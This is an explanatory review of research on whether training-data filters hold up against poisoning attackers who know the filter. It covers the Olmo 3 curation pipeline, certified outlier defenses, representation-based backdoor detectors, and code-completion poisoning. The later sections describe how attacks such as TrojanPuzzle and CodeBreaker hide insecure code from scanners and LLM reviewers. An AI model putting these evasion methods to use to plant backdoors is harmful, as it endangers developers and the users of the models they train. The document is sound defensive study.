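# Can training-data filtering be trusted against an attacker who knows the filter?

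## What a training-data filter does, and what it means for an attacker to know it

A training-data filter removes or rewrites examples before a developer trains a model on them. Developers of language models filter mostly to remove the duplicates, spam and broken text common on the web, because a model learns more from the same computing time without them. They now also use filters for security. Some filters are meant to keep out poison, which is training examples that somebody has planted to change how the finished model behaves. Others do knowledge filtering, which removes ordinary, legitimate text on a dangerous subject so that the model never learns about that subject.

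A filter can appear very effective against poison designed without considering the filter. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the poison with it in mind, is harder to stop. How much harder depends on what the attacker can find out and where they can act, so it helps to follow a document through the whole process.

### From web page to model

The owner of a biscuit recipe page can write to it, and so can readers who post comments. So can anyone who buys the address if the owner lets it lapse, a route that NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning. A crawler then copies the page, and extraction software strips out the menus and layout and keeps the plain text. From that point, outsiders have no direct control. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues,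 2026), site owners control who can post, the crawler's operators control what it captures, and developers control what survives curation.

Counts are available for the later steps because the Allen Institute for AI releases the data and tools behind its Olmo models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Blocklists of web addresses, limits on length, symbols and repetition, and a test for English cut these to 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies and repeated passages left 9.7 billion. A small classifier then scored every page for quality, and a sampling step dropped low-scoring pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. About 3.15 billion distinct web documents reached the final mix, roughly one in eighty of the original number.

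Most of the discarded pages are copies, foreign-language pages or junk, so an original, decently written recipe page in English has a much better chance of getting through than one in eighty. A decently written page with something planted in it presumably does too. Graf and colleagues point out that the standard filters target low-quality text and were not built to detect an adversary.

Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, then runs on this mix of about six trillion tokens (word fragments). Olmo 3 has a shorter stage after it, on 100 billion tokens, which again includes public text, partly as web pages and partly as question-and-answer material derived from Reddit. After that comes post-training, in which the model imitates good answers, learns from preference data (pairs of answers labelled to show which is better), and practises on tasks that a program can check.

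Sources disagree somewhat about who can add data to post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats post-training data as usually private and safe, and gives its attacker access only to public text. NIST observes that developers may deliberately collect instruction and feedback data from large numbers of people. Both can be right because practice varies. A paid rater is easier to identify than an anonymous commenter, but contributes to a far smaller dataset, where each example probably has more influence on the model.

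### Poison, trigger and backdoor

Suppose a nutmeg merchant wants cooking assistants to recommend nutmeg. The merchant publishes recipes in which the cook adds nutmeg whenever there is a blue teapot on the table. A model that trains on enough of them might pick up the habit. It would then give a normal biscuit recipe unless the user mentioned a blue teapot, in which case it would add nutmeg. The recipes are the poison, the mention of a blue teapot is the trigger, and the planted habit, which appears only when the trigger is present, is the backdoor. A developer who tests the assistant with ordinary questions will see nothing wrong. Poison can also work without a trigger, but the assistant would then add nutmeg to everything, and someone would be much more likely to notice.

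The usual measure of harm is the attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. Here it would be the share of teapot questions that get nutmeg. Researchers define success differently from study to study, so a 30% rate in one may not be comparable to a 30% rate in another. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) also found researchers using "stealthiness" both for poison that is hard to detect and for poison in small quantities. For a filter that reads documents one at a time, the difficulty of detection matters a great deal and the quantity hardly matters.

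### The families of filter

The filters that need the least compute are rules and signatures, which drop a page if its address is on a blocklist, it contains a known phrase or it has an odd ratio of symbols to words. Trained classifiers learn from labelled examples what to drop. *Olmo 3*'s quality scorer is one. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, describes another, which looks for text that the developers' policy prohibits. The report also describes rules, deduplication and two filters made from fine-tuned language models. Outlier detectors represent each example as a point in a mathematical space and remove points far from the rest. They rely on the idea, which NIST spells out, that poison typically differs from data the attacker does not control.

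A language-model judge reads an example and answers a question about it. Ettinger and colleagues used one to check the first pages of about 156 million academic PDFs for personal information. Rewriting filters keep every example but change its wording, in the hope of removing whatever carried the poison. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) gave a language model similar harmless examples and had it rewrite poisoned fine-tuning data. Across five known backdoor attacks and four models, the average attack success rate fell from 74.6% to 30.7%; without the harmless examples, it fell only to 40.2%. Even with those examples, the attacks still succeeded almost a third of the time, though nobody had redesigned them to survive rewriting.

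Rules, classifiers and judges mostly work as per-example filters, which assess each document alone. Outlier detection and deduplication compare documents with the rest of the dataset. The type of filter can determine whether poisoned examples are caught. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested a word-frequency filter and a language-model judge on poisoned datasets from earlier research, after tuning both to the poison in question. On a dataset that gives a model a Hitler persona, each filter caught every poisoned example. On a dataset about Israeli dishes, the judge again caught every one, but the word-frequency filter caught none.

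### Recall and false positives

A claim that a filter "caught every example" describes its recall, the share of poisoned examples it catches. Recall means little without the false-positive rate, the share of clean examples the filter wrongly removes. Even deleting a random tenth of a dataset, which Draganov and colleagues included as a control, has a recall of 10%.

Most filters produce a score, and the developer picks the threshold. Imagine a corpus of one million documents, 200 of them poisoned, with these invented results at three thresholds:

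| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Poisoned documents left | Clean documents lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50% | 0.1% | 100 | about 1,000 |
| Middling | 90% | 2% | 20 | about 20,000 |
| Strict | 99% | 20% | 2 | about 200,000 |

Moving from the middle threshold to the strict one catches 18 more poisoned documents and discards another 180,000 good ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many poisoned documents an attacker needs to plant the behaviour. If 20 are enough, the middle threshold doesn't prevent the attack.

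In practice the developer doesn't know the filter's recall on the actual training data. *TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a filter for multimodal data, assumes that the defender doesn't know how much of the data is poisoned and so can't simply remove that fraction. The developer can easily estimate the false-positive rate by running the filter on trusted data and counting what it flags. Estimating recall requires poisoned examples, and the developer has only those they collected or thought of. Adaptive attackers matter so much because recall depends on what they choose to write, while the false-positive rate depends on clean text, which they mostly leave alone. A recall of 99% on last year's poison therefore predicts recall only against attackers who write similar poison.

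### Degrees of knowledge

NIST classifies attacks as black-box, gray-box or white-box by how much the attacker knows about the whole system, and it counts adaptive attacks as white-box. A slightly different scale is more useful for filters, because an attacker may know a model well but know nothing about its filter.

The least informed attacker knows nothing about the filter. Hu and colleagues' attacker is close to this, since it can get documents into the corpus but doesn't know the model's architecture, the data mixture or the training recipe. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), which studies models that predict a number, assumes an attacker who knows everything about the model and the training data but nothing about the defence. The attack accounts for the risk of detection in a general way, without targeting a particular defence. It got past existing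 defences, and in some cases the defended model performed worse than an undefended one. An attacker's ignorance of the filter therefore offers less protection than one might expect.

At the next level, the attacker knows the type of filter. This is easy to learn because developers publish their filtering rules and borrow from each other. The rules for *Olmo 3* closely follow those of an earlier open corpus, so anyone who has read one description can make a fair guess at the next. A stronger attacker knows the exact filter, and *TraceGuard* tests its own defence against an attacker with this knowledge.

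At the last degree of knowledge, the attacker can run the filter before publishing anything. Graf and colleagues assume their attacker can use publicly released filtering tools, which is realistic for an open pipeline because anyone can download its quality classifier and deduplication code. An attacker who can run the filter can test each draft, rather than guess whether it will pass as someone who has only read about the filter must. The recall that the developer measured may then describe only the drafts that the attacker discarded. Graf and colleagues say that how much attackers gain from open pipelines remains to be analysed.

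Some defenses assume that the attacker knows only part of the filter. *SAGE* (2026) compares training examples with a small set that the defender has already verified as clean or poisoned. It assumes that the attacker may have the model that computes the similarities but does not know which examples are in the verified set. It makes no claim about an attacker who does know, and it leaves tests against adaptive strategies to future work.

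### Why assume the worst

*SAGE* states openly what has to stay secret, which is good practice in computer security. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces this practice to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher system must not depend on secrecy and should be able to fall into enemy hands without trouble. Claude Shannon later shortened this to the maxim that the enemy knows the system. Modern ciphers keep only the key secret, and the key is random and easy to replace. *SAGE*'s verified set is something like a key, but it is harder to keep secret because an attacker can study the kind of data it comes from, which isn't possible with a random key.

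One argument for the maxim is that somebody may find a hidden flaw. Another is the record of defences in the neighbouring field of adversarial examples, where an attacker alters the input to a finished model. NIST recounts how two researchers bypassed ten detection methods and another team circumvented thirteen defences by designing attacks for them. It says defences repeatedly passed tests against weak attackers and then broke under stronger ones.

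Secrecy still has some value. Hall and colleagues concede that an attacker who must first work out how a system operates has a harder job, but they object to relying on this as the main protection. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) ran nine attacks across 181 models and found that attackers were more successful when they matched the defender's choice between a defended and an undefended model, which suggests that hiding the choice can help. That study also used adversarial examples, so its result applies to poison only by analogy. In pretraining, timing matters too. The web data for Olmo 3 stops at the end of 2024 and the models came out late in 2025, so anyone who planted text for them may have written it before the final filter existed. But planted pages can stay online for the next crawl, and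 filters seem to change slowly. It seems reasonable to treat secrecy as a bonus and to distrust any recall figure that holds only while the filter is secret.

Researchers also reverse the test by telling the defender how the attack works and what it targets. Draganov and colleagues compare a "basic" defender, who looks for poison in general, with an "oracle" defender, who has a full description of the attack. The test is useful because no real developer knows this much. If the oracle's filter fails, knowing more about the attacker would not have helped. Success shows much less. In one of their checks, a judge with the attacker's codebook removed all 1,035 examples with hidden encodings and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones, but a defender without the codebook faces a different problem.

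### A bound or a price

Trusting a filter can mean two things. The stronger is trusting that the model's behaviour will change by no more than a stated amount, whatever poison the attacker writes within a stated budget of, say, 200 documents. A proved limit of this kind is called a certificate. Because it covers every possible poison within the budget, it holds even against an attacker who has read the filter's source code.

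The weaker meaning of "trusted" is that filtering makes harm harder to cause. Graf and colleagues calculate that if a share *p* of planted documents reaches the corpus, an attacker who needs *n* of them there has to plant about *n*/*p*. If the filter cuts *p* from one in ten to one in a hundred, the attacker has to plant ten times as many documents, which will deter some attackers but not others. Knowing the filter matters a great deal here, because an attacker who understands it can push *p* back up. Experiments, however thorough, support only this weaker claim, because a filter that withstands an adaptive attack devised by its own designers may still fail against a cleverer one.

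Knowledge filtering needs separate treatment because its adversary acts after training, with access to the finished model. A chemist who wrote a textbook chapter was not trying to get it past a filter, so the recall that a developer measures on a sample of such chapters should hold up fairly well on the rest. The adversary tries to extract dangerous knowledge that the filter missed or to supply what is missing. Measured recall helps a developer estimate the risk of extraction, but it is almost no help in estimating the risk that the adversary will supply the missing knowledge.

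## Outlier removal in classifiers

A certificate is easiest to get when both the model and the filter are simple. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) derived one for linear classifiers in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*. A linear classifier sorts examples into two classes by giving each feature (in an email, each word) a weight, adding up the weights and checking whether the total is positive. The defender marks out a region of normal-looking data, discards every training point outside it and fits the classifier to the rest. The attacker knows the clean data and the defender's whole procedure, and can add points but can't change existing ones. The attacker wants the finished classifier to make as many mistakes as possible.

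### The sphere, the slab and the worst allowed poison

Write an example as a list of numbers *x*, and let *μ* be the centre of the class whose label it carries, meaning the average of that class's examples. The sphere rule keeps the example only if it is close enough to this centre:

‖*x* − *μ*‖ ≤ *r*

The double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance, and *r* is a radius that the defender picks. The slab rule considers only the direction that runs between the two classes:

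|(*x* − *μ*) · (*μ* − *μ′*)| ≤ *s*

Here *μ′* is the centre of the other class, the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and *s* is another threshold. A spam message mislabelled as ordinary mail might be no further from the ordinary centre than many honest messages, and so pass the sphere rule, but lie far enough towards the spam side for the slab rule to remove it. Steinhardt and colleagues applied both rules together. As an example, they suggest thresholds strict enough to remove 30% of the data.

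The worst loss that poison inside the allowed region can cause is then

*M* = max over *P* in *F* of [ min over *θ* of *L*(*θ*; *C* ∪ *P*) / *n* ]

*C* is the clean training set, with *n* points. *P* is the poison, with *εn* points, so a budget of *ε* = 0.03 allows three poisoned points per hundred clean ones. *F* is the region the rules allow, and *θ* is the classifier's list of weights. *L* is the total loss over the clean and poisoned points (*C* ∪ *P*). The loss on a point is zero if the classifier gets it right with enough margin, and it grows the further the point falls on the wrong side. The attacker chooses the allowed poison, then the defender fits the best available classifier. *M* is the defender's average loss when the attacker makes the best possible choice.

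Recall appears nowhere in this expression. The calculation lets every poisoned point in *F* through and limits what those points can do from there.

Nobody can search through every possible *P*, so the calculation reverses the order of play. It fixes a classifier first and then looks for the poison that is worst for it. Because losses simply add up, the worst poison for a fixed classifier is one allowed point repeated *εn* times. For any *θ* at all, therefore,

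*M* ≤ *L*(*θ*; *C*) / *n* + *ε* × (the largest loss of any single point in *F*)

Every classifier gives a valid upper bound on *M*, and an algorithm searches for the classifier that gives the lowest one. The filter affects only the last term of the bound, where a smaller region leaves less room for a damaging point. The same search also produces an actual attack, and the loss from that attack is a lower bound on *M*. The two bounds nearly met on the two image datasets in the study, so the upper bound there was close to the true value of *M*.

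Getting from *M* to the classifier's loss on new data takes two assumptions. First, loss on the clean training data must be close to loss on new data, which is reasonable for a large dataset and suitably restricted weights. Second, the filter must not remove clean points that the classifier needs. The loss must also be convex, or roughly bowl-shaped, so that training always reaches the best fit. The loss of a neural network isn't convex, and Steinhardt and colleagues say that an attacker might exploit this by steering training into a bad solution. Later work produced certificates for neural networks using other methods, such as training many models on separate parts of the data. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents what it describes as the first general framework for exact certification of standard, unmodified training.

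The calculation needs the clean data, which a developer with a possibly poisoned dataset doesn't have. Steinhardt and colleagues offer it as a way to assess a filter's design on known datasets, and say it doesn't guarantee how a deployed system will perform.

### How the bound fared on real data

The answer varied greatly between datasets. In the table, the filter either uses the true class centres, which no real defender would have, or estimates them from the poisoned data.

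| Dataset | Error without poison | Error when the filter has the true centres | Error when it estimates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 (13,007 handwritten 1s and 7s) | 1% | at most 4% in any attack tried, certified below 7% (30% poison) | 40% (30% poison) |
| Dogfish (1,800 photographs of dogs and fish) | 1% | at most 4% in any attack tried, certified below 10% (30% poison) | 22% (30% poison) |
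| IMDB (25,000 film reviews) | 12% | 23% (3% poison) | not tested |

This kind of filter seems to work less well on text than on images. On the image datasets, a filter that uses the true centres withstands a very large quantity of poison. The two classes lie far apart, and a point that satisfies both rules can't do much damage. On IMDB, 750 planted reviews nearly doubled the error even though all of them had to pass a filter that used the true centres. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the number of features. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film, and each irrelevant word enlarges the region the filter allows without moving the two centres further apart. Enron, a collection of spam and ordinary email, was also much easier to attack than the image datasets.

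A reviewer for NeurIPS (2017), which published the work, doubted how much follows from such figures. The attack targets one classifier, so a different one might resist the same 750 reviews, and the reviewer also warned against inferring that a model is robust because the method finds no weakness in it. The complaint about IMDB is fair, because the 23% figure depends on both the dataset and the classifier. If the warning means that the image results show nothing, it is too strong. A low ceiling applies to every attack within the budget, including those nobody has tried, though only for that classifier and those rules, and only as far as the approximations hold.

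The last column matters most for a working filter, because a real defender has to estimate the centres by averaging data that includes the poison. Enough poison drags a centre towards itself and tilts the slab, so that points far outside the original region now fall inside it. On MNIST-1-7 the error reached 40%, compared with a certified limit of 7% for a filter with the true centres, though both image datasets stayed safe with up to 5% poison. Once the region depends on the poison, repeating one point is no longer the worst case, the attacker's points have to be considered jointly, and the proof that floor and ceiling converge no longer applies. A modest set of trusted examples can therefore help a lot if the filter uses them to define what is normal, which is also the reasoning behind the verified set in *SAGE*.

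### Poison that passes for normal

Sphere and slab are only two ways of measuring how unusual a point is, and a better measure might have worked for text. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), by the same three researchers, tested five anomaly detectors, including the sphere and the slab. (A revised version, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2021), appeared in the journal *Machine Learning*.) Of the other three, one removed points that a first-pass model fitted badly, another removed points lying off the main directions in which the data vary, and the third removed points with no close neighbours.

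Attacks designed to evade the filters raised the error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. The poison amounted to 3% of the training set, or about 124 emails for Enron. Older attacks that did not account for the filters failed against them, so a developer who had tested only with those attacks would have concluded that the filters worked.

All five failed largely for the same reason: an attacker who knows a detector's rule for what counts as unusual can search for the most damaging poison among the points that satisfy it. Many harmful points usually do, because a point can be harmful without being unusual. The two properties go together in poison designed without the filter in mind. Koh and colleagues also placed poisoned points near one another, which hides them from a detector that looks for isolated points. A tight group also has more influence than scattered points on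 what the detector learns to treat as normal.

### Filters that use the model's own representations

A spam classifier that gets a quarter of its mail wrong will soon be taken out of service, but one with a backdoor might stay in use for a long time. *M* does not limit the harm a backdoor can do, because the test data contain no triggers and so the backdoor adds nothing to the loss. Filters against backdoors therefore need some other evidence. In November 2018, the month in which the attacks on anomaly detectors first appeared, two groups proposed looking for it inside the trained network.

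An image classifier turns a picture into a series of internal lists of numbers. The later lists, which researchers call representations, reflect the features the network uses to classify the picture. Suppose an attacker adds a small mark to pictures of stop signs and labels them as speed-limit signs. A network trained on these pictures will put marked stop signs and real speed-limit signs in the same class, but it will rely on the mark only for the stop signs. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, expected this difference to be visible in the representations.

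Their method, activation clustering, first trains a network on the suspect data. It then takes each training example's representation from the last hidden layer, groups the examples by label, compresses each representation to about ten numbers and divides each class into two clusters. Because this step returns two clusters whether or not the class is poisoned, the method needs another test to decide whether either is suspicious. The most reliable test Chen and colleagues found was to train a new network without the cluster and then use it to classify the cluster's examples. The test compares *l*, the number of examples the new network assigns to their existing label, with *p*, the number it assigns to the most common other label. If *l*/*p* is below 1, the cluster counts as poison. A network that never trained on the stop signs labelled as speed limits classifies them as stop signs, so *l*/*p*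 is close to zero. For clean clusters, it was well above 1. Another test needs less computation and uses only cluster size, since clean classes split between 50/50 and 70/30, while a poisoned class splits into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one.

With 10% poison in handwritten digits, clustering separated poisoned from clean examples with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for the same clustering on raw pixels. On traffic signs and film reviews, the accuracy was 100%. It stayed near 100% when Chen and colleagues merged several kinds of digit into one class or drew the poison from several classes at once, either of which could have made the poison harder to separate.

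Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, score each example individually. They too train a network on the suspect data and work through one label at a time. Let *R*(*x*) be the representation of example *x*, and *R̄* the average representation of all examples with that label. The method finds the direction *v* along which the representations vary most, and gives each example the score

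*τ*(*x*) = ( (*R*(*x*) − *R̄*) · *v* )²

Each example's score is its squared distance from the class average, measured only along *v*, the direction in which the class varies most. If a class contains a group of poisoned examples some way from the rest, the gap between the two groups adds a lot of variation, so *v* tends to point across the gap and the poisoned examples score high. The developer removes the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times the maximum number the attacker might have planted, and trains again from scratch.

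Tran and colleagues also prove when this works. Let *ε* now be the poisoned share of the class, and let *σ*² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. If the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6*σ*²/*ε*, then some cut-off along *v* misses less than a share *ε* of the poison and flags less than a share *ε* of the clean data. This requires the averages to be about 11*σ* apart at 5% poison and about 24*σ* apart at 1%, so a smaller group of poisoned examples has to stand out more. Tran and colleagues note that they did not try to find the best constants, so the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight.

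They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. As few as 250 poisoned images produced a backdoor that worked on more than 90% of test images with the trigger. After filtering and retraining, the misclassification rate on those images was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. As written, the procedure removes 375 images from every class, so even when it works perfectly it discards about 3,500 clean images out of 50,000. It also requires a complete training run on the suspect data before filtering can start, which takes little compute for small photographs but would be a serious obstacle in pretraining a language model.

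Tran and colleagues' theorem applies only to poison that separates from the clean data, and nothing in the proof obliges an attacker to write such poison. It is therefore weaker than a certificate such as *M*, which covers any poison inside the region. Tran and colleagues argued that poison would tend to separate because the trigger is such a strong clue to the label that a network is likely to amplify it, and the filter detects the amplified signal. They concluded that the signatures present "a certain barrier" to the design of backdoor attacks. Chen and colleagues argued that an attacker who controls only the data would have to produce poison that resembles the target class inside a network whose design and training settings somebody else chooses. They wrote that at first glance there was "no obvious way to circumvent the defense", though they called for further work.

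### When the poison does not separate

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) introduced an attack with a somewhat different purpose, using poisoned images without the visible trigger and wrong label of earlier attacks. The study tested spectral signatures on these images and made the filter's task easier by specifying which class was poisoned. The filter flagged 135 images in a class with 100 poisoned ones. For most pairs of classes, none of the 135 were poisoned, and in the best case the filter found almost half of the poisoned images. Flagging 135 images at random would have caught about 15. A filter that removes outliers can do worse than chance if the poisoned images are closer to the middle of the class than the clean ones are.

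Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, then challenged the assumption that poisoned and clean examples form separate clusters. They first confirmed that it held across a diverse set of existing attacks. By then, researchers were claiming nearly perfect recall with hardly any false positives for newer filters based on the same assumption. Earlier work had hidden the clusters, but mostly by giving the attacker control over training itself, which is far more power than someone who plants data has. Qi and colleagues let the attacker control only the data, the same restriction Chen and colleagues had based their argument on.

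Qi and colleagues started from two explanations of why poisoned examples separate from clean ones in a network's representations. In one, the network learns to respond so strongly to the trigger that this response outweighs everything else in the image. In the other, it learns a shortcut for poisoned examples that is unrelated to how it recognises ordinary ones. Under both explanations, separation depends on the trigger determining the label by itself. Qi and colleagues therefore designed poison that forced the network to use the trigger together with the normal content of the image, and they made the poisoned examples more varied to keep them from clustering. The representations of poisoned and clean examples then mixed, and the existing filters of this type failed.

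A trigger with less influence over the network should also make a weaker backdoor. Qi and colleagues ran into this problem and found a way around it. Their attacks kept a high success rate, and accuracy on ordinary images barely fell. Separation was therefore a feature of the attacks published up to then, and a backdoor can work without it.

### What a score against older attacks measures

The 99.97% for activation clustering was measured correctly, but on poison that nobody had designed to avoid forming its own cluster. Chen and colleagues couldn't think of a way around their own filter, but that added little reassurance. It took three and a half years for somebody to publish a way around it that needed only control of the data. Tran and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the network's architecture and training algorithm, but their tests weren't adaptive because they didn't change the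 poison to use what such an attacker could learn about the filter.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) gives a reason to expect the pattern to continue. Detecting backdoored examples is ill-defined without some assumption about the data or the attack, so every filter relies on one, stated or not. For example, the recipes with nutmeg and a blue teapot could be a merchant's poison or a real custom in some town, and no one can tell which from the recipes alone. A filter that removes them relies on an assumption about how poison differs from customs, and an attacker who learns that assumption knows what to avoid.

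Older attacks are still worth running, because a filter that fails against them can be dropped at once and some real attackers will copy a published method without adapting it. But testing a filter against an attacker who knows it requires identifying the filter's assumption, using poison that violates it, and measuring how much the success rate falls or how many more poisoned examples the attack needs. On MNIST-1-7, when the filter used the true centres, poison that stayed inside the region it accepted could do little harm. Attackers could evade the filters based on representations with only a small loss in success rate or a small increase in the number of examples.

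The classifiers in these experiments are tiny by current standards, and their error rates don't indicate how a language model would behave. But the filters are still in use. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models of program code, and Draganov and colleagues tried both spectral signatures and activation clustering on instruction data. The reasoning about assumptions also applies in these settings because it doesn't depend on model size.

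## Code-completion models and security scanners

Program code should be one of the easier kinds of training data to protect, because a competent programmer can often tell that a line is insecure, and tools can find many such lines automatically. You can't tell from recipes alone whether pairing nutmeg with a blue teapot is poison or a local custom. A filter for code can use a standard of security that doesn't come from the training data, so it depends less on guesses about how poison differs from ordinary data.

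Code-completion models suggest the next few words or lines as a programmer types. Developers train them largely on code that programmers share in public repositories on sites such as GitHub, and the owner of a repository can put anything in it. An attacker can plant insecure code there, hoping that a model will learn to suggest it and that other programmers will accept the suggestion.

### Poison in plain view

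Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020), in *You Autocomplete Me*, showed that poisoning training data can work without any disguise. They trained two code-completion models, one based on the language model GPT-2 and the other on an older design called Pythia, on 2,800 popular repositories. To this data they added at least 800 files in which the programmer chose an insecure setting. The trigger was an ordinary programming step, such as choosing an encryption mode, so the attacker didn't need access to the victim's code.

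Poisoning raised the share of test files in which GPT-2's top suggestion was the insecure encryption mode from 0% to 100%, and the share in which it was an obsolete connection protocol from 2.2% to 90.5%. The protocol attack worked on Pythia about 40% of the time, but the encryption attack never made the insecure mode Pythia's top suggestion. Both poisoned models completed other code as accurately as models trained on clean data, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

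Schuster and colleagues then tried activation clustering and spectral signatures, and gave both filters samples of the attacker's poison, which no real defender would have. Activation clustering caught 73% to 100% of the poisoned files but also flagged 34% to 88% of the clean ones. Spectral signatures did well against the protocol poison in Pythia, catching at least 98% of the poisoned files and flagging about 20% of the clean ones. On GPT-2, they did no better in any of the four tests than deleting the same share of files at random. In one of those tests, they flagged 80% of the poisoned files and 83% of the clean ones.

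The filters probably could not separate the poisoned files from clean ones because each poisoned file was an ordinary file with a line or two added, and its representation mostly reflected the ordinary part. They failed even without an adaptive attack, since Schuster and colleagues had not designed the poison to evade them.

They also considered a much cruder filter that drops unusually large repositories. The poison came to about 180,000 lines of code, and only 1.5% of repositories have more files or bigger ones, so a single repository holding all of it would stand out. But repositories above that size supply about 42% of the training code, so a developer can't simply drop them. The attacker can also spread the files over many small repositories.

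### Where scanners do not look

Static analysis works much better against this kind of poison. A static analyser, or scanner, examines a program without running it and compares it with rules that describe known flaws. It needs no trained model, and it works equally well on one poisoned file or a thousand. In *TROJANPUZZLE*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) applied an existing rule from Semgrep, an open-source scanner, to openly insecure poison of the sort Schuster and colleagues had used. The rule found every poisoned file containing the flaw it describes.

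Scanners normally skip comments and similar explanatory text because a computer never runs them, so an insecure line there can't harm the program. But a language model learns from comments as well as code, so the same line can still affect a model trained on it. The first of two new attacks in the study exploited this by putting the poison in text that scanners ignore.

A defender who knows which flaw to expect can still catch this poison by searching the whole file, including comments, for the telltale text. The second attack, TrojanPuzzle, therefore leaves out part of that text. The model later fills in the missing part with text from the programmer's own file. This violates a more basic assumption, that training data must contain a piece of text to teach a model to write it.

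Aghakhani and colleagues measured how much the hiding weakened the attack by fine-tuning models with 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters. The main training set had 80,000 Python files, of which 160, or 0.2%, were poisoned. They tested four kinds of flaw, each with 40 unfinished programs that the model had not seen. An attack succeeded on a program if at least one of the model's suggestions contained the planted flaw. The table gives averages over the four flaws and three rounds of training.

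| Model and training set | Suggestions per program | Open poison | Poison where scanners do not look | Poison with part left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters, 80,000 files | 10 | 41.88% | 41.25% | 20.42% |
| 350 million parameters, 80,000 files | 50 | 56.88% | 54.58% | 38.54% |
| 350 million parameters, 160,000 files | 10 | 36.25% | 34.79% | 20.0% |
| 2.7 billion parameters, 80,000 files | 10 | 35.42% | 34.58% | 18.54% |

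Evading the scanner barely reduced the attack's success, since the first two attacks did about equally well throughout. Evading a search for the telltale text halved the success rate when the model made ten suggestions. Such a search therefore weakens the attack but doesn't stop it. The smaller model produced the planted flaw for only about 4% of the programs before any poisoning, and for about 20% after the weakest attack. The reduction is smaller when the model makes more suggestions. At fifty, the attack that leaves out part of that text loses only about a third of its success.

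The attack also depends on the victim's file containing the missing piece. For three of the flaws, between 88% and 98% of the relevant files in the study contained it, but for the fourth only 37% did. Counting a success when any one of ten suggestions is insecure also overstates the attack's success, because a programmer may look at only the first.

The tests may also have favoured the attacker because the researchers added the poison, which consisted of groups of near-identical files, after removing duplicates from the clean data. A pipeline like the one behind Olmo 3, which removes near-copies, might have deleted much of it. Aghakhani and colleagues argue that an attacker could make the copies less alike. That seems likely, but they report no test of whether the attack would then work as well.

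### Flaws in disguise

A defender can counter both attacks simply by deleting all comments before training. This removes any poison in the comments, but also useful information, because comments help a model connect code with its purpose. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CodeBreaker, an attack designed with this defense in mind. CodeBreaker puts the flaw back into working code and uses GPT-4 to rewrite that code so that it does the same thing but no longer looks like the flaw the scanners detect.

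Almost any program can be written in many ways, and a scanner's rule covers only some of them. Yan and colleagues tested rewritten versions of 15 flaws on five scanners. Three scanners missed every rewritten version of the flaws they had rules for. Yan and colleagues had not used the other two to design the rewrites, so those results better indicate how an attacker would fare against an unknown scanner. SonarCloud missed at least 94% of the versions of each flaw. CodeQL did best, but it missed 62% of the versions of the flaw it caught most often and every version of several others.

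Most disguised flaws got past language-model reviewers, even though these reviewers can consider what code does as well as how it looks. In 27 of 30 samples, GPT-4 neither reported the planted flaw nor raised a new objection. In the other three, it objected to features of the disguise. Llama 3 and Gemini Advanced, which the attack had not targeted, caught one and five of the same 30 samples, respectively.

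Current models are much better than these older reviewers at finding flaws in code, but the attacker can use a current model too. A better reviewer would also have to raise fewer false alarms. GPT-4 tended to flag code that used some ordinary programming functions, which the disguises often relied on. When Yan and colleagues gave it 20 harmless snippets that used one of these functions, it reported all 20 as vulnerable. For another function, it reported 13 of 20. A developer who filtered on those reports would lose a lot of good code.

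Unlike TrojanPuzzle, CodeBreaker lost little of its effect when its poisoned code was disguised. In a test on one flaw, a model with 350 million parameters trained on the disguised poison gave at least one insecure suggestion for 25, 23 and 18 of 40 programs after one, two and three rounds of training, compared with 22, 22 and 21 for openly insecure poison. However, the attacker had to change the code more to get it past a stronger reviewer. Yan and colleagues scored how closely the structure of the rewritten code matched the original, with 1 meaning identical. For one flaw, the average was 0.60 for versions that got past the scanners and 0.30 for those that got past GPT-4. Code that has changed so much might look odd to a careful human reader, though most participants in a small user study accepted the disguised suggestions without looking closely.

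### What scanners catch when nobody hides

CodeBreaker does not show how well a scanner detects poison that was not designed to evade it. The perfect score in the TrojanPuzzle study came from a rule for the exact flaw the attack used. A developer filtering a real dataset has to run a general set of rules, which may not cover the flaw the attacker chose.

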